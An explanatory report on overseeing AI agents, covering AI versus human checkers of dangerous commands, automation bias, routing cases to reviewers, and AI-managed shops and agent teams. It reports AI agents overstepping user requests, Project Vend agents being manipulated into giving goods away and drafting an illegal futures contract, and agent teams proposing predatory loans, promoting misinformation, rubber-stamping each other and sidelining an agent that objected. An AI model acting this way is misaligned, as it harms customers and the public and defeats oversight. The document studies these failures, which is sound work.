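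Weaker overseers can still limit a stronger agent if they learn how it has behaved. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that combines the objections of several weaker models and adjusts how cautious they are as violations come to light. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% in a programming test and 10.9% in a set of text-based games. The method's guarantee depends on someone finding out after each step whether a violation occurred. Many companies would learn this late or only from another fallible checker, which would weaken the assurance.

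For ordinary mistakes, using a stronger checker has given mixed results. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests to a more capable model from each vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a reasoned verdict and the software treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, this raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

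Training a model specifically to check may work better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on their labelled agent runs. Scout located the first mistake more often than much larger general-purpose models, both on runs held back from training and on scientific tasks, which its training had not included. When agents attempted each task several times and Scout chose one attempt, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of programming problems.

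## Do people and AI together catch more than either alone?

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared the AI checker with people on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding session. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

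The testers refused the command 143 times, and auto mode blocked it 937 times. Both caught it 137 times, auto mode alone caught it 800 times, and the testers alone caught it 6 times, so together they caught it 943 times.

| | AI blocked it | AI let it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the AI could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, a catch rate of 89.6%. The rate was 89.0% for the AI alone and 13.6% for the testers alone.

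Gooen expects people and AI to fail in different ways, and here they largely did. The correlation between their errors was only about 0.09, lower than for any pair of AI judges in Kohli's study. The low correlation made little difference because the testers missed so much. Even if the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI missed, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. A flawless reviewer could have added only 11 percentage points, because the AI missed only about 11% of the commands.

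The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. An engineer protecting her company's live database might read much more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Users at home may be less careful and often face less obvious cases. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure either side's false-alarm rate. Anthropic sells the product that performed better.

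### Why people approve almost everything

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start, so tiredness might not explain the whole drop.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. If 20 actions in 10,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Comparing permission requests with plans is more informative. Users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

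A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so 39% isn't a catch rate. But it does suggest that users read and object when they get a question they can answer, which a permission request often isn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval, sometimes because users had turned off all requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

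Refusing an agent's requests doesn't always help either. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

Many users of Claude Code have stopped reviewing commands altogether. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An organisation could still say such a product has a human in the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give that name to claims like this, which reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect.

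Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages don't show how often either kind of session gets flagged.

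### What happens when people can overrule the AI

In the calculation above, a person can add to the AI's catches but can't undo them. Many products instead ask the user what to do when the AI flags something. The combined catch rate is then at most A × (1 − r), where A is the AI's catch rate and r is the share of correct flags that people overrule.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 actions, and the other seven went further than the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

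One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, an AI model referred all seven actions that overstepped to the user, along with three of the 11 required actions, and let the other eight through. But people approved 46% of the oversteps it had flagged, so only 54% were stopped. The group that reviewed everything stopped 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant asked about an overstep, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of oversteps, and the difference from the group that reviewed everything is unlikely to be due to chance.

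Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group with the AI checker, 84% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan counted the call as an overstep because nobody had requested it. The money and messages also weren't real. Still, 43% of the group let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need. The requests described each action neutrally and gave no reason for the referral, so users had little sign that the AI had flagged these actions as different. Explaining the objection might have helped, though the explanation could also mislead people when the checker was wrong.

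### Giving people the cases that the AI finds hard

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use people only where they were likely to do better than the AI. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

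The AI checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

They then accepted the AI's verdict if confidence was above 62%. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of several people recruited online, who had no particular skill at fact-checking.

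| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence but not its verdict | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives the first figure as 84.7%, still below the AI's. All these figures measure accuracy, which falls when a checker rejects a true sentence as well as when it accepts a false one.

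The rule sent people 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The gain from routing is

s × (h − a)

where s is the share of cases that go to people, h is people's accuracy on those cases and a is the AI's. Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which is the whole improvement from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the remaining sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time. Sending people those as well would have lowered overall accuracy.

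The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so a company applying it to new cases might gain less. "People" here means an average of five or six raters per sentence. For an organisation that can afford only one reviewer per case, the more relevant comparison is between the AI and a single person, whose accuracy was lower.

### Why it can hurt to show people the AI's verdict

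The AI is often wrong about its doubtful cases, but its work might still help the people who check them. Jain and colleagues gave groups of raters different parts of that work and compared them with a group that had no help. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other published averages.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
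|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This automation bias matters more after routing, because the AI was wrong on about two in five of the doubtful sentences, compared with about one in eight of the full set. Raters who followed it on the doubtful sentences therefore lost most of what they had gained.

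Evidence alone worked better because raters still had to reach a conclusion themselves. A relevant quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't help, perhaps because there was so much to read that they ignored it. These raters were right 64.9% of the time.

Neither warnings nor money prevented automation bias. Raters had read that the AI could be misleading and saw a reminder on screen. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on sentences that the AI had got wrong.

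When raters were given evidence, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from experience, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

Raters improved with practice. In a third round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, presumably because experienced raters could find good sources themselves. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still worked, and reached 90.3% accuracy with no AI help for the raters. An organisation that tests an interface on new staff may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

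### Does routing work for other tasks?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. Jain also led this project, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. This time, the researchers set the cut-offs on one part of the data and tested them on another.

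The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone. The study was far too small to show whether a difference of that size was real.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If a rule had sent people exactly those questions, accuracy would have been about 78%. The AI's confidence couldn't be used to find them, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the three sets of questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

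People seemed to have the most to offer in detecting deception. In one set, where they did slightly better than the AI (83.3% to 81.7%), people noticed attempts at manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. In another, where people did worse than the AI, they spotted things that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI spotted sabotage within routine operations.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, and the improvement on those it had got wrong was small enough to be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

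Another method split each question into smaller parts and asked people only about the parts where the AI was unsure. It helped with reading long texts but not with detecting deception. If a conversation was about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. Experts might do much better than these volunteers, especially on the hardest science questions, and another model's confidence estimates might be more accurate.

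A third fact-checking experiment supports routing but had a different result for showing people the AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the rest along with its prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of routing. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident.

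The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the DeepMind study, showing raters the AI's verdict alone did no significant harm. Raters became significantly worse at judging the cases the AI got wrong when they also saw its reasoning or confidence. A persuasive explanation may do more harm than a verdict alone.

### What hundreds of experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

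On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions (g = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

The results depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One group of researchers ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in both of these:

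| Task | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule.

In more than 95% of these systems, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The average loss is therefore evidence against this common form of human in the loop. It is weaker evidence about routing, in which people never see most cases, or about a rule that lets either checker block an action. Under that rule, the combined catch rate can't fall below the AI's as long as the person doesn't change how the AI works, but false alarms will usually increase.

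Most of the AI systems in that review predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second result comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI on its own.

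Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not be the cause, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments, so an average loss doesn't mean that a particular shop's refund process would get worse if it added a manager.

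Some teams of people and AI clearly do better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with the help of two AI systems. They answered just over a third of the questions correctly alone and 81.7% with the AI systems. Picking the better AI for each question in hindsight would have given about 75%. People gave an answer that differed from both AIs' answers only 7.7% of the time, so much of their contribution was recognising a good answer. That is easier in a quiz than in a refund case, where the customer and the AI might both leave out the fact that matters.

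### Rare errors make vigilance expensive

Even a person who could catch the AI's mistakes needs a reason to keep looking for them. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that, as AI errors become rarer, a company has to pay more to keep its reviewers vigilant. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the online shop can't see how carefully its reviewer reads, so it pays her a bonus for each refund decision that turns out to be correct. Careful reading costs her effort worth £1 and catches every error. If she approves a refund unread, the decision is still correct unless the agent made a mistake. Reading therefore raises her chance of the bonus only by p, the agent's error rate, and is worth her while only if

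p × bonus ≥ £1

| Agent's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes reading worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £10 |
| 1 in 100 | £100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 |

A reviewer who reads everything would collect this bonus on every refund, including those that were already correct. If 1 in 100 refunds were wrong, the shop would pay £100 per refund for £1 worth of reading, so it would rather accept the errors.

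Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, in which the reviewer can choose how much effort to make. If e is her effort, c(e) its cost to her and q(e) her chance of catching an error, she increases her effort until

bonus × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is what a little more effort earns her, and the right side is the burden of that effort. To keep her effort the same when p halves, the shop has to double the bonus. More complex schemes, such as rewards for a high average score, don't solve this. If pay depends only on whether the results are correct, it has to rise without limit as errors become rarer.

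The shop could instead pay the reviewer a bounty for each error found. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a £100 bounty would make reading worthwhile and cost the shop an average of only £1 per refund. But the reviewer might read for weeks without earning anything, and somebody would have to confirm that each reported error was real.

Yin and colleagues propose paying the bounty only for planted errors, which nobody has to confirm. If the shop plants an error in 5% of refunds and pays the reviewer £20 for each one she finds, careful reading earns her an average of £1 per refund, however good the agent becomes. She must not be able to tell refunds with planted errors from ordinary ones, or she will look only for the planted errors.

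The model assumes that reviewers respond to money as a rational person would. The DeepMind bonus casts some doubt on this, because it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. But it did raise unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, which is where vigilance matters.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a similar model and tested it with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs. The recruiters tried less hard when the AI was better. A company might therefore get better results from a weaker system that keeps its staff alert. It might also rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, which could be cheaper for £12 phone cases but not for £5 million payments.

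### When adding people would help

The routing formula, s × (h − a), shows what an organisation needs for people to improve on a good AI checker. People must be more accurate than the AI on some group of cases, so that h is greater than a. The organisation must be able to recognise those cases in advance, and people must keep their advantage when they work with the AI.

People are most likely to do better than the AI when they know something it doesn't. For example, a manager at the shop can phone the customer or examine the returned laptop. Jain and colleagues also consider humans more accurate, by definition, on questions about what people value. That is true of people collectively, but a single clerk can still misjudge what customers would consider fair. The set of cases where people do better shrinks as the AI improves and grows if staff get better at the job.

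Finding those cases requires evidence about the particular task. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves this in a simplified setting, where each team member gives a probability that matches how often it is right. A rule for combining their answers is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst member only if it essentially always follows the same member, except when another member is completely certain. An organisation that knows nothing about where its people and its AI go wrong therefore can't be sure that combining their answers will do at least as well as the worse of the two.

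When the AI's confidence is reliable, it is the easiest way to decide which answers people should review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes another method, in which a company's experts evaluate a set of the AI's answers by the standards they use for their own work. The company then uses those evaluations to decide which later answers it can release without review while keeping errors below a chosen rate. The experts' time limits how many answers they can evaluate. Choosing what to review is also easier when the AI's weaknesses are predictable. If the refund agent reliably misreads photographs of damage but never gets a price wrong, the shop knows to send claims that depend on photographs to the manager. It would be harder to choose which claims to send if the agent made slightly fewer errors but in no clear pattern.

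The last requirement is easy to overlook because the person still appears to be making a decision. A reviewer who accepts every AI verdict has the same accuracy as the AI, so h equals a and she adds nothing to overall accuracy. Suppose 10% of refunds go to a manager, and on those refunds she would be right 85% of the time working independently, compared with 75% for the AI. Her independent review would raise overall accuracy by one percentage point. If she copies the AI's answer on a random half of those refunds, she raises it by only half a point.

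Independent judgement also requires some independent information. *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, describes a study of several hundred radiologists in which the AI outperformed about three-quarters of them. Yet radiologists with access to the AI did no better on average than those without it. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated its opinion as separate evidence, although it came largely from the same scan they had just examined. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests that a slightly weaker AI that draws on different information could be more useful to a radiologist. In the shop, the AI could check the delivery records while the manager looks at the photographs, and each could reach a verdict before seeing the other's.

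## What happened when AI agents managed other AI agents

Besides approving or refusing individual actions, a manager sets targets, decides when to make exceptions and should notice when a subordinate's work is going wrong. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave these duties to an AI agent in a real shop.

### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

Project Vend began with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

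The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and gave discount codes to people who asked. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

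### A manager with targets

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an agent called Seymour Cash managed the shopkeeper agent. The manager could set measurable goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the shopkeeper had to report back in a separate channel. In one message, the manager set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, banned margins below 50% and required its own approval for all financial decisions. Revenue so far was $2,649.20, and the manager miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too little.

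Anthropic had deliberately given the shopkeeper no access to payment systems, so a person was involved in every purchase of stock and the manager was not the last check on spending.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

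Some of those customers may have deserved leniency, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approvals were mistakes. It does note that the seller gives up the whole price with a refund or store credit, but only part of it with a discount.

The percentages don't show whether the shop became more or less generous overall. Suppose it had been losing $1,000 a month to discounts and $500 to refunds. After the change, it would lose $200 to discounts and $1,500 to refunds, for a total of $1,700 instead of $1,500. If refunds had started at only $100, the total would have fallen from $1,100 to $500. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the manager. The manager's rule about margins applied to prices and didn't mention refunds, so leniency may have moved from discounts to refunds.

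The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the shop. Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

### The onion contract

An Anthropic engineer asked the shopkeeper whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Neither agent objected. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan.

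This is a clear case of false agreement. The manager had every opportunity to stop the contract but worked out its terms instead. The person who caught the problem had no formal checking role and happened to know an obscure law. A company can't rely on such luck, but it can make it more likely by letting many people see what its agents are planning.

Having an AI manager didn't settle who was in charge either. At one point the AI shopkeeper accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a human colleague was the new chief executive. The people running the experiment had to restore the AI manager to its post.

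### Why procedures seemed to help more

Anthropic says the manager had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which it considers unsurprising because both ran on the same underlying model. Its report on the first phase had warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made both agents act like a friend who wants to be nice.

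By contrast, Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the shopkeeper had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

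The procedures may have helped because they added new information, such as a supplier's price, instead of a second reading of the same request. Dividing the work also seemed to help. A third agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit, so the shopkeeper could concentrate on food and drink.

This was not a controlled experiment. Between the phases, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and gave the shopkeeper a customer database, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost. It also opened shops in New York and London. Meanwhile, employees were growing tired of haggling, which would have reduced discounts under any manager. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes steady weekly profits from October 2025, but it is not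 known how much any single change contributed to them.

The effects of both the manager and the procedures are uncertain, because Anthropic didn't run matching shops with and without the manager, or remove the procedures to see whether losses returned. It also didn't report a trial with a manager built on a different model, so the shared model is a plausible but untested explanation for the manager's leniency.

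Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which ran the experiment and sells the model. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

### The same shop in a newsroom

Anthropic let journalists test both versions of the shop for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes the test.

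The first version used the older model and had no manager. It began with $1,000, and Stern had to approve its purchases. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat and soon talked the agent into cutting every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Human approval didn't prevent any of this, but Stern wanted to see what the agent would do and may have approved purchases that a shop owner would refuse.

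The second version, introduced after a week, used a newer model, added the AI manager and allowed orders of up to $80 without human approval. The changes worked for a while. The manager ended the free promotion, and the shopkeeper turned down price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter made a false claim about who controlled the business, and everything became free again.

This failure differs from the onion contract because both agents were suspicious at first. The shopkeeper reported an apparent fraud, and the manager told it to accept nothing until one of several named people had confirmed the claim. That was the right instruction, but the manager later gave way. Software that locked the prices until one of those people replied would have enforced the instruction regardless of any later conversation.

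Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents may have lost track of their goals as the conversation grew longer than the model could handle well. Anthropic told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. It is unclear from the trial what the manager contributed, because the model and the spending rules changed at the same time and the journalists had already had a week's practice.

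### From a fridge to whole shops

Andon Labs' vending machine experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (Shopifreaks, 2026) describes a lead agent that acts as a "mechanical CEO" over other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

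When a manager hires people, its mistakes are much more serious than giving away a snack. If a shop always has a lead agent, we can't tell how it would have done without one. Finding out requires an experiment in which the same models attempt the same tasks under different arrangements.

### Does a coordinating agent improve results?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT compared ways of organising AI agents, using six kinds of task and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In another, several agents worked separately and software simply joined their answers together. In a third, a coordinating agent divided up the work, checked the results and combined them. All arrangements had the same total computing budget.

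The table shows the share of tasks each completed. Some figures in the middle column are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Task | One agent | Team without a coordinator | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
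| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

The coordinated team outperformed the uncoordinated one in five of the six tasks, but it clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis. On a simple average of the six tasks, the single agent scored 45.5%, the uncoordinated team about 38% and the coordinated team about 44%. The corresponding figures in the study's summary are 46.6%, 37.0% and 46.3%, which match the averages for the four tasks other than software and command-line work.

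The records of the agents' work help explain why results differed between tasks. For a question about a company, one agent could read the news, another could read the official filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. The coordinator then had three useful reports to combine. Making an object in Minecraft took a single agent three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and finished. The coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

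A coordinator seems to be particularly good at noticing what a team has forgotten. Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use something they had already established at a rate of 24.1% without a coordinator and 8.3% with one. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, and accumulated numerical errors from 23.2% to 18.3%.

The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in uncoordinated teams but 4.4-fold in coordinated ones. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on the agents' records, so they don't mean that teams failed 17 times as often. From the averages above, teams without a coordinator failed about 14% more often than a single agent, and teams with one failed about 3% more often.

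Under this kind of oversight, the coordinated team also took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for one agent. The team didn't necessarily need a manager. In the four-task summary, agents that discussed the task as equals and reached a consensus completed 47.7% of tasks, compared with 46.3% for coordinated teams.

An organisation with a limited budget might do better to spend it on the workers than on the manager. In a smaller test on web research, teams with strong workers and a weak manager outperformed teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models.

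The benefits of coordination mostly disappeared once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of tasks alone. Newer models may pass that level on many more tasks, which would leave a coordinator less to add. The experiment can't isolate the effect of checking, because the same agent also planned and delegated. The software and command-line tests used only 20 cases per combination of model and arrangement, so small differences in those results are weak evidence.

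### Better business results, worse conduct

A team can also meet its target by doing things that a single agent would refuse to do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. The other two were software projects in which a manager agent divided up the work and each programming agent had to get a colleague's approval.

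With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consulting projects, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. One project asked how a bank could earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues explain that the single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable borrowers and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that would lead to automatic refinancing offers.

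AI judges scored the consulting proposals, so people also rated 74 of them without knowing which system had written each one. Like the AI judges, they rated the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the AI judges' scores.

The way the teams divided the work caused part of the problem. An agent asked only for financial projections had no reason to consider who would be harmed, and when a manager left a limit out of an assignment, the agent doing the work tended not to apply it. In the consulting teams, when an agent raised ethical concerns, the others didn't reply and then stopped including that agent in emails.

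Having agents approve each other's work did little to correct this. One software project was a news recommender meant to attract readers without spreading misinformation. In one pair of runs, misinformation made up 20% of the single agent's top 50 articles and 88% of the team's. One agent on the team had written a document promising to limit misinformation, while another had written code that ranked it higher. In a different run, an agent whose own design was more balanced approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

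Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is responsible. They don't test this explanation separately, but they report that simple review-based fixes did not close the gap.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company staffed by five agents with separate roles. In the fifth round, all five received decisive evidence that the company's official record was wrong. None corrected it, and they produced five more reports based on the old version.

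Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, including hierarchies and groups of equals, and found that the team's structure made little difference. Changing the model had a larger effect in most projects. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting projects and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a project on treating sepsis. In the news project, the single agent and the team both behaved better with the newer model, but they improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.142.

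### What happens when the reviewer is removed

Researchers can also measure a reviewing agent's contribution by removing it from a finished system, which made the results worse in several specialised systems. *MAC-AMP* (2026) describes a system for designing antimicrobial molecules that uses reviewers from three different vendors, and reports that all four measures of quality fell without them. One reviewer mainly reduced toxicity, while another pushed the designs towards greater potency, so they were not simply repeating each other's judgements. In *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026), removing the review agent led the system to claim that its library lacked a part it had already retrieved.

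These tests often remove more than the reviewer. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for updating clinical guidelines in which an AI reviewer compares the work of parallel agents and a human expert also takes part. A single agent working without the reviewer or the expert still found 92.6% of the relevant literature on average, but it was much worse at deciding which studies to include and let in many irrelevant articles. This suggests that the agent needed help with harder judgements, but because the test removed the AI reviewer, the expert and the other agents together, it doesn't show which of them the agent needed.

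Adding a layer of review can also make a system too lenient. *AstroReview* (2025) tested AI reviewers on proposals for telescope time. The version that used several reviewers, another agent to combine their reports and a reliability check was the best at recognising good proposals, but it judged only 46% of weak ones correctly, which is worse than chance. The weak proposals were deliberately worsened copies of successful ones, so some may still have deserved approval.

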